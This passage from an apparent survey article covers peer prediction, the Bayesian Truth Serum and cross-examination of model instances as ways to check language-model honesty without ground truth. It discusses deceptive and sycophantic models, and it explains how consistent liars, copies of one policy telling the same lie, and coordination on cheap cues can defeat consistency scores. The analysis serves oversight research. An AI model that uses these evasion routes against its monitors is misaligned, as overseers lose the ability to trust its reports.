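To do without a shared prior, they suppose that each participant and each scorer draws its prior independently from one population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody expects to gain more than a small amount *ε* by lying. This holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of participants and the number of scorers are both at least

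(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × ln( (*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ* ).

Here |*A*| is the number of possible answers, *I*₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, and *L*₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. An *L*₀ of 1 means that no two priors differ by more than a factor of about 2.7. For a four-option question with *I*₀ = *L*₀ = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 1,500 participants and 1,500 scorers. Fewer may well be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the training experiment had only four participants and one scorer. The theorem gives little assurance at that size, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

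### Repairing a model trained to deceive

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without ground truth. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of 37,079 in 85 subjects. SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of their size, scored the answers. The researchers formed 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They used the correct answers only to measure the result.

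The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when the researchers instead ranked the answers by scores from a model judge, whether the judge was the same tiny model or one with 7 billion parameters.

This result is encouraging for a scorer that could not have answered many of the questions itself, but the task was favourable. Three of the four copies were answering honestly, so the score mostly had to identify the deceptive one, and training on the preferred answers could simply make the damaged model write like an undamaged Llama again. The same training barely changed a Llama that nobody had trained to deceive. The experiment therefore supports using the method to restore truthfulness that a model has lost, but does not yet show that it can correct an honest model's mistakes.

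### Smaller scorers and larger ones

In a separate set of tests, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of one model either honest or deceptive instructions and measured how well the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and the scorers between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the scorer became weaker relative to the participants. It still worked when the participants were over 100 times the scorer's size, whereas model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

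The trend held when the participants were from different model families. It also appeared with the question-answering model from Wen and colleagues, which had learned to mislead evaluators without being instructed to.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone relies little on testimony, so a lie does little harm and barely lowers the liar's score, but a juror who can't has to rely on it, and a false statement makes her predictions of the other answers worse. Another possible explanation is that a capable scorer notices that Alice's earlier answers, which are in the prompt, are false and allows for this. A consistent liar would then be as informative as an honest source.

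The relation to size is less regular in the individual pairings. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 78.5% of questions with a 360M scorer and 80.3% with a 0.5B scorer. The share fell to 44.3%, worse than chance, with a 3B scorer, but was 74.1% with a 7B scorer from the same family.

Telling honest answers from deliberate lies is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the correctness of individual answers. The "consistency" column gives results for a simpler method, included for comparison, which scores how well the answers fit together.

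| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

With a 7B scorer, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations in the table to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That can explain only part of the weakness, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. It also can't make a good score's correlation negative.

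The gain in log probability rewards informative answers, and the correct answer isn't always the most informative. If a strong scorer already gives the right answer a high probability, seeing that answer barely improves its predictions of the other participants' answers. A wrong answer may improve them more, because it suggests that the question is misleading and that the other participants made the same mistake. This may partly explain why the larger scorers did badly, particularly since most participants in this test were small models that often answered incorrectly.

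Scores track accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects. The correlation between a model's mean score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology. It was only 0.02 in the humanities, and it was −0.56 across general-knowledge domains, where models tended to score higher in the subjects they were less accurate in. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the scores work better in science and mathematics because participants' priors differ less there. Another reason may be that a derivation gives the scorer many steps to compare, while a recalled fact comes with little reasoning to distinguish it from a popular mistake.

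Whether the score favours true answers thus depends on the subject and the scorer. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several scorers on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, so the method needs some ground truth to set up, though not to run. It is also slower than judging. Scoring two 8B participants with a 7B scorer on all 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a 7B judge to mark one model.

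### When several participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive, to see what happens when more than one participant lies.

With a 7B scorer, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group or more. SmolLM-360M, a much weaker scorer, still gave the honest participants higher scores when the group was evenly split. When three of the four participants were deceivers, different analyses of SmolLM-360M's scores gave conflicting results.

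The researchers also calculated what a participant would have scored by switching strategy while the others kept theirs. With the 360M scorer, honesty scored higher in aggregate on this measure, even against three deceivers. Deceivers can still outscore honest participants in the same run because they have different answers to predict. In a group with three deceivers, the honest participant has to predict three lies, while each deceiver has to predict two lies and one honest answer. The theorem is about the gain from switching, but the training used the raw scores, which are all an overseer sees when ranking answers from a single run.

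### Peer Elicitation Games

When answers are limited to "correct" and "incorrect", an overseer can measure the relation between answers by counting, without a scorer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one model answer questions and three others, called discriminators, judge whether each answer was correct. The discriminators came from different base models, in the hope that their errors would differ.

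For each pair of discriminators, the method counts four kinds of question: *a* on which both say "correct", *d* on which both say "incorrect", and *b* and *c* on which they disagree in one direction or the other. It then calculates the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts,

*ad* − *bc*.

If two discriminators judge four answers and both accept the same two and reject the other two, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. If one discriminator accepts everything, *c* and *d* are zero, so the determinant is zero too. When *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are shares of questions instead of counts, *ad* − *bc* is half the average chance-corrected agreement score. The determinant is then 0.04 for the honest raters in the example from Miller and colleagues.

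A discriminator's payment is the product of two such determinants, one from each half of a batch of questions, summed over its peers. The two determinants have the same expected sign, so the expected payment is never negative, although the payment for a particular batch can be negative if it has only a few questions. Chen and colleagues prove that honest judgments maximise a discriminator's expected payment whatever strategies the others use, which is a stronger property than equilibrium. However, even a single discriminator that reverses all its judgments receives the same payment as if it were honest, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same.

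Over ten rounds, the method adjusts the probabilities that each discriminator initially assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" so as to raise its score, without retraining the models. A majority vote of the adjusted judgments then decides which answer to accept.

| Test | Best comparison method | Best single discriminator, before | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
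| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues compare the last column with the first and report a large improvement. The gain on ARC-Challenge falls from 9 points to about 4 when measured against the best single discriminator, a harder baseline. Much of the improvement came from weak discriminators catching up with the strongest one. On ARC-Challenge, two of them rose from under 60% to about 86%, while the strongest went from 82.9% to 85.0%. All the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the improvement there means little.

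The guarantee assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models process their inputs separately, but Zhou's judges also worked separately and still shared errors. One discriminator was also the model that generated the answers. Using different base models may offer less protection against shared errors than it seems to, since *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models agreed on errors 43.9% of the time when they came from different pre-training lineages and 42.0% when they came from the same one.

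### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another way to avoid both a known prior and a separate scorer in 2004. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how the whole group will answer. If *x̄*ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ the geometric mean of the predictions for that share, and *y*ₖ the respondent's own prediction, a respondent who gave answer *r* scores

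ln(*x̄*ᵣ / *ȳ*ᵣ) + *α* Σₖ *x̄*ₖ ln(*y*ₖ / *x̄*ₖ).

The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of respondents say they have cheated on their taxes and the group predicted 20%, that answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The second part rewards accurate predictions, with a weight *α* that is often 1. Honesty raises a respondent's expected score because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A respondent who has cheated expects cheating to be more common than the rest of the group thinks, so her true answer is the one she expects to be surprisingly common. In a large group with a common prior, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium.

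In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested whether this method helps combine language models' judgments. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every variant of the method was less accurate than a plain majority vote, by a statistically significant margin of only about one percentage point. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern. The method did estimate confidence better, with a calibration error 21 to 32% lower than majority voting's.

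Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the failure of the method's assumptions. The models learned from much the same data, so their errors aren't independent, and the percentages they state are samples of text that needn't reflect any coherent belief. However, Liu used the scores to combine answers, not to reward the models, so the test provides little evidence about the incentive. It also doesn't rule out better uses of the same idea. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a variant that uses many questions to estimate how the models' answers correlate, instead of asking the models for predictions, and proves that it has an advantage over majority voting.

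Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 answers from one model, each with a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true", and treated each sample as a separate respondent. After training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure from the user on 4% of questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A control that rewarded correct answers did about as well.

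The effect carried over poorly to other models. On the same test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size changed their answers slightly more often after training. A Phi-3 model improved, but only at a checkpoint the researchers chose by looking at its accuracy, because further training had made it give the same answer to every question. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test questions.

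It is also unclear whether the serum's incentives produced the improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues found that rewarding the predictions alone gave a drop of about 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score, although the prediction part doesn't depend on the answer. They suggest that telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward may have had its own effect.

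Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a version whose guarantee also covers small groups, didn't reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum has weaker guarantees and doesn't use predictions. It rewards an answer *x* that matches a peer's in proportion to 1/*R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is how often the model has given that answer before. It reduced sycophancy by 15 points, so Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers matters more than the strength of the equilibrium guarantee.

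The paper also proves that a group can't score higher on the first part of the serum by agreeing on a different answering rule. The group can get the same score by reversing every answer. To prevent this, the paper relies on the model's starting point, since an ordinary assistant model is already close to honest when training begins.

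## Why a consistent liar scores as well as a consistent truth-teller

Logical checks, agreement and information gain compare answers only with one another, so a false set of answers that fits together as well as the true set gets the same score. A consistent liar exploits this by answering every query as if one particular false state of the world were true. The Bayesian Truth Serum also has this weakness, since reversing every answer leaves a group's score unchanged.

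### Every possible world passes

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a crate holds medicine (A), whether it left port in May (B) and whether the buyer has paid (C). Each can be true or false regardless of the others, so there are eight possible worlds. To check the model's answers, she adds three compound questions and asks each in a separate query. The table gives the correct answers in each world.

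| A | B | C | A and B | B or C | Exactly one of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no | no |

Six yes-or-no answers can combine in 64 ways, and the checks reject the 56 that aren't in the table. They are good at catching carelessness, since a model that guessed the compound answers would pass only one time in eight. But the checks accept all eight rows in the table, and only one is true. If the crate holds medicine and left in May but the buyer hasn't paid, the true row is the second. A model that answers "no" to everything then gets five of the six answers wrong and still has a perfect score. More compound questions would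 not help, because each row determines the answers to them, and the liar can give the answers that fit the row it has chosen.

The same argument works for any set of questions. Without ground truth, an overseer can use only relations among the answers that hold in every state of the world she considers possible. If a model gives the answers that would be correct in any one of those states, all the relations hold, and a score that depends only on them is at its maximum. She could exclude some states by adding a relation that fails in them, for example that this exporter never ships medicine, but the check would then depend on a claim about the world and be only as reliable as that claim.

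Mathematics is a partial exception, because a false mathematical claim contradicts the axioms and so isn't true in any possible world. A finite set of checks can still miss the contradiction. If a model wrongly claims that a large number is prime, it can also claim, without contradicting itself, that the number isn't divisible by 3, 5 or 7, and it may be right about those three. The overseer exposes the error only if she asks about an actual factor and does the division, which gives her ground truth.

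When the answers are probabilities, even more sets of answers get a perfect score. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the rows in the table, so a forecast that puts all its weight on one false row also gets a perfect score.

An honest forecaster can even score worse on consistency than a liar. Suppose an event will not happen. A fallible but honest forecaster gives it a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, while a liar gives 1 and 0. The liar's arbitrage score is zero, while the honest forecaster's is about 0.01, which is enough to fail Paleka and colleagues' threshold. The Brier score, which uses the outcome, reverses the ranking. It averages about 0.2 for the honest forecaster and 1, the worst possible value, for the liar.

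Certainty also makes the arithmetic easier. A liar who uses only 0 and 1 can pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks by reading its answers off one row of a truth table. An honest forecaster who is unsure has to make her probabilities add and multiply correctly across separate queries. She can raise her consistency score by pretending to be certain, whichever outcomes she claims to be certain of.

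### Four pairs of strategies

Statistical scores have the same problem, but they differ in which lies they reward. Suppose two reporters answer yes-or-no questions for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Each reporter privately sees the correct answer with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. Their private signals match with probability 0.68, because both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04.

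The table shows the average score per question for four pairs of strategies. An inverted reporter says "no" when she sees "yes" and "yes" when she sees "no". The log gains are in bits (base-2 logarithms). One scorer always assumes both reporters are honest, and the other has learned how their reports are actually related.

| Strategies | Agreement | Agreement minus chance | Log gain, scorer assumes honesty | Log gain, scorer has learned the pattern |
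|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| One honest, one inverted | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.296 | 0.096 |
| Both inverted | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Both always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 |

The scorer that assumes honesty initially gives the second answer a probability of 0.5. Given the first answer, it gives a matching answer 0.68 and a different one 0.32. A match therefore scores log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.444 bits, and a mismatch scores −0.644 bits. Honest reporters match 68% of the time, so they average 0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644, or about 0.096 bits.

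When one reporter inverts her answers, the pair matches only 32% of the time, and the first three scores fall. The fourth doesn't fall as long as she always lies in the same way, because a scorer that has learned the pattern can predict from her "yes" that the other reporter will probably say "no".

When both invert their answers, the answers match as often as honest ones do. All four scores are the same as if they had answered honestly, so no rule in the table can detect the inversion.

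Always answering "yes" produces perfect agreement. It scores 0.444 with a scorer designed for honest answers, because that scorer counts every match as agreement between two people who looked separately. A scorer fitted to the always-"yes" pattern predicts the second "yes" with certainty even without the first, so the first adds no information and the score is zero. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance also gives zero.

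The dishonest pairs are equilibria in the same sense as the honest one. If both reporters invert their answers and only one returns to honesty, her agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.32. If both always say "yes" and only one returns to honesty, her agreement falls from 1 to 0.5, and her log gain from the scorer that assumes honesty falls from 0.444 to −0.100. With the other scorer she gets zero whether or not she switches, so she has no reason to prefer either strategy.

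A centre that makes its forecasts from a fixed prior misreads the reports whenever respondents aren't honest, and its mistakes can raise their pay. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) call this the "unknown strategy" problem in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They point out that the Bayesian Truth Serum avoids it by using respondents' own predictions, which change along with their strategies.

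The incentive theorem that Qiu and colleagues proved for language models uses a scorer that assumes honesty for the case of lying alone, and one that has adjusted to the participants' strategy for other equilibria. Using both is reasonable within the theorem because the scorers are also players with a reason to adjust. In the experiments, the scorers could adjust only by learning from the three earlier questions and answers in the prompt, which probably puts them between the last two columns of the table.

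### What the theorems allow

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that peer prediction always has an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. In many early schemes, raters scored higher in such an equilibrium than by reporting honestly. In the example from Miller and colleagues, honest raters average about −0.63, while raters who all always say "good" score ln 0.71, or about −0.34.

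Since designers can't remove every dishonest equilibrium, they try to make the dishonest ones pay less than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues define two versions of this goal. A scheme is strongly truthful if two reporters earn more by both being honest than by using any other pair of strategies, except that they may earn the same if both apply the same relabelling. A scheme is informed truthful if nothing pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the signal pays strictly less. The second definition also allows honesty to tie with strategies other than relabelling. A proof that honesty is the "highest-paying equilibrium" may therefore mean only that honesty ties for the highest payment.

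Agreement minus chance is strongly truthful for the two reporters in the table. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this guarantee covers only yes-or-no signals that are positively correlated. With three possible answers, the rule can reward people for being vague. Suppose two graders sort 30 essays into weak, fair and good, and each uses every grade ten times. They agree on 5 weak essays, 5 fair ones and 8 good ones. On another 8, one says "weak" and the other "fair", and on the last 4 exactly one of them says "good". Their agreement is 18/30, or 0.60, and chance would give 0.33, so they score 0.27. If both wrote "weak" on every essay they thought fair, the overseer would learn less, but their score would rise. Agreement would be 26/30, or 0.87, and chance would give 0.56, so they would score 0.31.

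This problem is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The simple rule works only if each grade one student gives makes every different grade less likely from a second student grading the same work. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more.

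Their own rule, Correlated Agreement, counts two different grades as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Under this rule, the honest graders in the example score 0.31, and graders who merge "weak" and "fair" now score the same rather than higher. The rule is informed truthful for any pattern of signals. On about half of the course questions, it also ruled out ties from merging grades. They prove that for some patterns no scoring table can make the scheme strongly truthful, even if the designer knows all the statistics.

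Merging reduces mutual information in the essay example, so a scorer that has learned the pattern would reward it less. Relabelling is harder to remove. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment rule can always pay honesty more than relabelling unless the designer knows something about the prior. For example, 65% of diners in one town might have a good impression of a restaurant, while a second town is its mirror image, with 65% having a bad impression. Honest reports from the first town are statistically identical to swapped reports from the second, so a rule based only on reports must pay them equally. The same is true of honest reports from the second town and swapped reports from the first. Honesty therefore cannot pay more than swapping in both towns, because honest diners in the first would have to earn both more and less than honest diners in the second.

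*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to do without a known prior, and the proof applies to both. One is to ask the reporters for predictions, as the serum does. The other is to learn from many similar questions how the answers are related.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how a designer who knows the prior can make truth-telling focal, meaning that it pays everyone strictly more than any other equilibrium. For yes-or-no signals, the paper finds that the original peer prediction method has between seven and nine equilibria. In its example, 60% of diners have a good impression, and the seven equilibria include honesty, always saying "good", always saying "bad", and saying "good" 59% of the time regardless of the meal. Swapping the two answers is not an equilibrium,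 because if everyone else swapped, "bad" would become the more common report and a diner would do best to say "bad" whatever she thought.

A mechanism can make honesty focal in two steps. First, it uses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium that uses the signals. Then it fines each reporter when all the others give the same answer. Her own answer doesn't affect the fine, so her incentives don't change, but a group that always says "good" now loses money.

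The method needs a known prior in which the two signals aren't equally likely, and enough reporters that honest ones will rarely all agree by chance. Kong and colleagues calculate that at most 30 reporters are needed in one fairly unfavourable case, and note that the goal can't be achieved with only two. These conditions are hard to meet with language models. An overseer seldom knows what share of the answers to new questions should be "yes". Honest copies of one model may also agree on most questions, in which case the method would keep penalising them.

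Experiments with people suggest that the other equilibria can matter in practice. Kong and colleagues describe a study by Gao and others in which online workers were truthful more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The study may understate how well peer prediction works, because the task took little effort and nobody told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem. That study allowed many possible answers, which made it harder for people to settle on the same one.

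### Agreeing on a cheaper cue

The proofs compare honesty with other ways of reporting the same private signal, but reporters could base their answers on something else. Students grading essays could go by length or syllables per word, and people labelling images could report the colour of the top-left pixel. Shnayder and colleagues give these examples and credit the objection to a 2016 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

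Reporters can score much higher by coordinating on answers to a different question. Suppose the two reporters from the earlier table are asked whether documents contain a serious error, but both say "yes" whenever a document has more than ten pages, which is true of half the documents. Their answers now have nothing to do with errors, but they always agree. Agreement minus chance rises from 0.18 to 0.5, and the log gain from a scorer that has learned the pattern rises from 0.096 bits to 1 bit. If only one reporter goes back to judging the documents honestly, her score falls.

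The data processing inequality gives no protection here, because the page count isn't a transformation of a reporter's opinion about errors. Shnayder and colleagues show that honesty is safe under Correlated Agreement if reporting any other cue would score lower. That condition is most likely to fail on difficult questions, because careful reviewers often disagree about a subtle error but can easily agree on the page count.

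A scorer that can see the cue offers some defence. Qiu and colleagues' scorer reads the question before making either forecast. If the document were part of the question and the earlier examples revealed the page-count rule, the scorer could predict the target's answer without the source's help, and the gain would disappear. A cue that the participants detect but the scorer misses would still produce a gain. For language models, such cues might include an assumption hidden in a question's wording or the most common answer in the training texts. Small scorers presumably miss more of these cues, which is a possible drawback of using a scorer much weaker than the participants.

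### One policy writes every answer

Shnayder and colleagues consider relabelling a minor problem among people, as do Kong and Schoenebeck. Reporters would have to coordinate and take a risk, and they would gain nothing over honesty. A language model's answers need no such coordination because they all come from one policy, the rule by which the model's weights turn a prompt into an answer. Training can change all the answers together, and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover that case.

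Part of the guarantee does survive. Suppose a policy starts honest and training makes it a little careless, so that each of the two reporters ignores the question with probability *s* and says "yes". If they do this independently, their agreement is

0.68 − 0.36*s* + 0.68*s*².

As *s* rises, agreement falls at first, even though both reporters are changing together. They share one score, so the effect of a small joint change is almost the sum of the effects of the two individual changes, each of which lowers the score. Agreement is lowest, at 0.63, when *s* is about 0.26. Small training steps would therefore push a policy below that level of *s* back towards honesty and one above it towards always saying "yes".

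Honesty and inversion are separated in a similar way. If each reporter independently inverts her answer with probability *r*, agreement is 0.5 + 0.18(1 − 2*r*)². Agreement falls from 0.68 at *r* = 0 to 0.5 at *r* = 0.5, then rises back to 0.68 at *r* = 1. A policy that shifted gradually from honesty to inversion would have to pass through a stage where its answers were random and scored badly.

These losses occur because the two reporters give wrong answers to different questions, but a single policy can make them err on the same ones. Suppose training affects only the questions about drug safety, and the policy inverts both reporters' answers to those. Agreement remains 0.68 however many questions the topic includes, so the inversion doesn't change the score. If anything else in training favoured false answers about drugs, the consistency reward would not counteract it.

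Always saying "yes" on one topic raises agreement immediately. If the topic makes up a share *t* of the questions, agreement is 0.68 + 0.32*t*. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the gain if the comparison questions come from all topics. With *t* at one third, the corrected score still rises from 0.18 to 0.23, because the topic is now a cue available to both reporters. Taking the comparison questions from the same topic would fix this, but the overseer would have to know which topics to separate, and a policy could use much finer distinctions than topic.

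The theory for people excludes this possibility by assumption. Shnayder and colleagues treat all tasks as identical apart from the signals they produce, and they show each reporter the tasks in a random order so that two people cannot agree to lie on, say, every third one. Shuffling doesn't help with a language model, because both instances can tell what a question is about from its text.

Long answers offer some protection because they can be false in many ways. Two liars who invent their stories separately will probably invent different ones, which are poor predictors of each other, whereas honest answers share the same facts. Qiu and colleagues found results consistent with this. They were concerned that their score might simply favour the larger group, as the scorer that assumes honesty does when some reporters invert yes-or-no answers. So they tested three honest and three deceptive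 models, one of each from three model families. If only group size mattered, honest and deceptive answers should have tied, but the scores still distinguished them.

However, the deceptive models in that test were told to lie convincingly, but not which lie to tell. A single policy trained on the score could learn to tell the same lie every time. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover deception by one participant acting alone, and they leave collusion to further research.

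Once a policy consistently tells a false story, the incentives that discourage an honest policy from changing an answer also discourage this one from correcting an answer. The model that answered "no" to all six questions about the crate was wrong on five of them. If it corrected only one of those five answers, it would fail at least one check, and its consistency score would drop.

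## Putting questions to separate instances of a model

A liar can easily keep to one false state of the world when answering only six yes-or-no questions about a crate. But an account of how a clinical trial ended has hundreds of details, and a liar is unlikely to have decided them all in advance. Cross-examination exploits this by separating the witnesses, asking each about details that a prepared story would not cover, and comparing the answers. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. When Daniel questions them separately, they name different kinds of tree.

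An overseer can do the same with instances of a model. Suppose two instances have each read a 500-page file on a drug trial, which she has no time to read, and both report that the company stopped the trial because it ran out of money. In fact, the company stopped it because a patient had a seizure. She first makes sure that the instances can't confer through shared memory, shared files or a transcript in which one could read the other's answers. Then she asks both for details that the claim doesn't give but the file would if the claim were true, such as which investor withdrew, in which month, and how many patients were still enrolled. Finally, she compares how often their answers match with how often honest instances match on such questions, since honest readers of a long file also make mistakes. "The file doesn't say" shouldn't count as a match, because two liars could give that answer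 every time.

Unlike a court, she can also copy a conversation just after the model has made its claim and put a different question to each copy, so that no answer influences another. The copies share the claim and everything that led up to it, so this tests only the details the model gives afterwards. Starting two instances from scratch is a stricter test because they must also arrive at the same claim.

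*Telling FIBS* (2026), which builds conversations for training and testing lie detectors, uses thirteen kinds of follow-up question. Some are fixed, such as asking whether the last answer was truthful or where it came from. Others, which another model writes for each conversation, commit the model to specifics or to implications of what it said. The tailored questions are more useful for cross-examination, because a liar can prepare an answer to "Are you sure?" without knowing anything about the case.

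### Truth as a meeting point

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called such answers focal points, because each person picks them expecting the other to do the same. Witnesses who want their answers to match but cannot confer have the same problem, and the truth is a natural focal point for them. Each saw what happened and knows that the other did too, and they can use what they saw to answer questions they did not expect.

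The argument is familiar from discussions of oracle AIs, which are systems confined to answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is about such systems. If an overseer rewards isolated oracles for matching one another, each should give the answer it expects from the others. The true answer is usually the best guess, because there are many possible false answers and only one true one.

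However, separate instances can also tell the same lie without conferring. If they all have a reason to want the drug approved, "no serious side effects" is an obvious answer. They may also all say that the trial stopped because the money ran out, since that is a common reason. They are least likely to agree on a false answer about details that don't matter to their aim and have no usual answer, such as the month or the number of patients, so those are the details to ask about.

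A lie gets harder to keep consistent as the story grows, because each new detail has to fit all the earlier ones. Ten details form 45 pairs that could contradict each other. A liar can reduce the effort by changing as little as possible. If an instance reports everything in the file accurately except the seizure and its consequences, most questions about the trial will get true and matching answers. Only questions close to the seizure could expose the lie, and the overseer doesn't know which those are.

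*Rift* (2026) reports a possible sign of the extra effort inside two models. An internal measure called residual rank was higher for every lie the models invented than for the matching true answer, and it rose further when the researchers told the models to hide the lie. The paper cautions that the longer prompt may have caused the further rise.

### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described witnesses who are individually unreliable but who independently tell the same detailed story. He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, because they would be unlikely to invent the same thing by chance. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a crime has *N* equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit with probability *r* and otherwise names one of the others at random. If two independent witnesses name the same person,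 the probability that they are right is

*r*² / ( *r*² + (1 − *r*)²/(*N* − 1) ).

With two suspects and witnesses who are right 80% of the time, the probability that two witnesses who agree are right is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. With 101 suspects and witnesses who are right only 20% of the time, it is still 0.86. Agreement between two people who are usually wrong is therefore quite convincing when there are a hundred wrong answers to choose from, which is why cross-examiners ask for specifics.

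The result depends on two conditions. Each witness must be at least slightly informative, because if both name suspects at random, their agreement leaves the probability at 1/*N*. The witnesses must also be independent. If they make identical errors, they always agree, so the probability in the two-suspect case with 80% witnesses stays at 0.8 however many witnesses there are. If the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise judges independently, agreement raises the probability to 0.86, which is less than half the gain from fully independent witnesses.

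The philosopher Erik Olsson emphasizes both conditions in *Against Coherence* (2005). He proves that even when they hold, no measure of coherence can guarantee that, all else being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann reach a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The value of agreement depends on how reliable the witnesses are and how many other answers they could have given. Without estimates of both, an overseer cannot treat a consistency score as a probability of truth.

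### Instances with the same weights

Suppose the overseer asks the two instances five questions about the trial's finances, and each question has four plausible answers. If both instances invent their answers at random, the probability that they match on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If honest instances match on 95% of such questions, they match on all five 77% of the time. Five matches are therefore about 790 times as likely from honest instances as from instances that invent their answers at random.

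But instances with the same weights tend to make up the same answers. If each instance gives the same made-up answer to a question with probability 0.9, both give it 81% of the time, and they match on all five questions with probability at least 0.81⁵, or 35%. Five matches then favour honesty by at most 2.2 to 1. The overseer would need more than 40 questions to get evidence as strong as she got from five when the answers were random. And since one policy produces every answer, training could raise the 0.9 to 1, after which no number of questions would help.

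She can make invented answers vary more by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, or by wording the questions differently for each instance. Honest answers will also vary more, but probably by less, because the file still constrains them. At a temperature of zero, two instances with the same prompt give nearly identical answers whether they are honest or not, so a match isn't evidence of honesty.

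Separating instances is more useful when they have different reasons to lie. An overseer could tell one instance that its report will decide whether the drug is approved and tell the other that it is taking a reading test. If the reports differ, the stakes have probably affected at least one of them. A lie-detection contest held in July 2026 and described by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a similar comparison to define lying. The organisers asked a model the same question several times with no pressure to lie, treated a consistent answer as its belief, and labelled later statements that contradicted it as lies.

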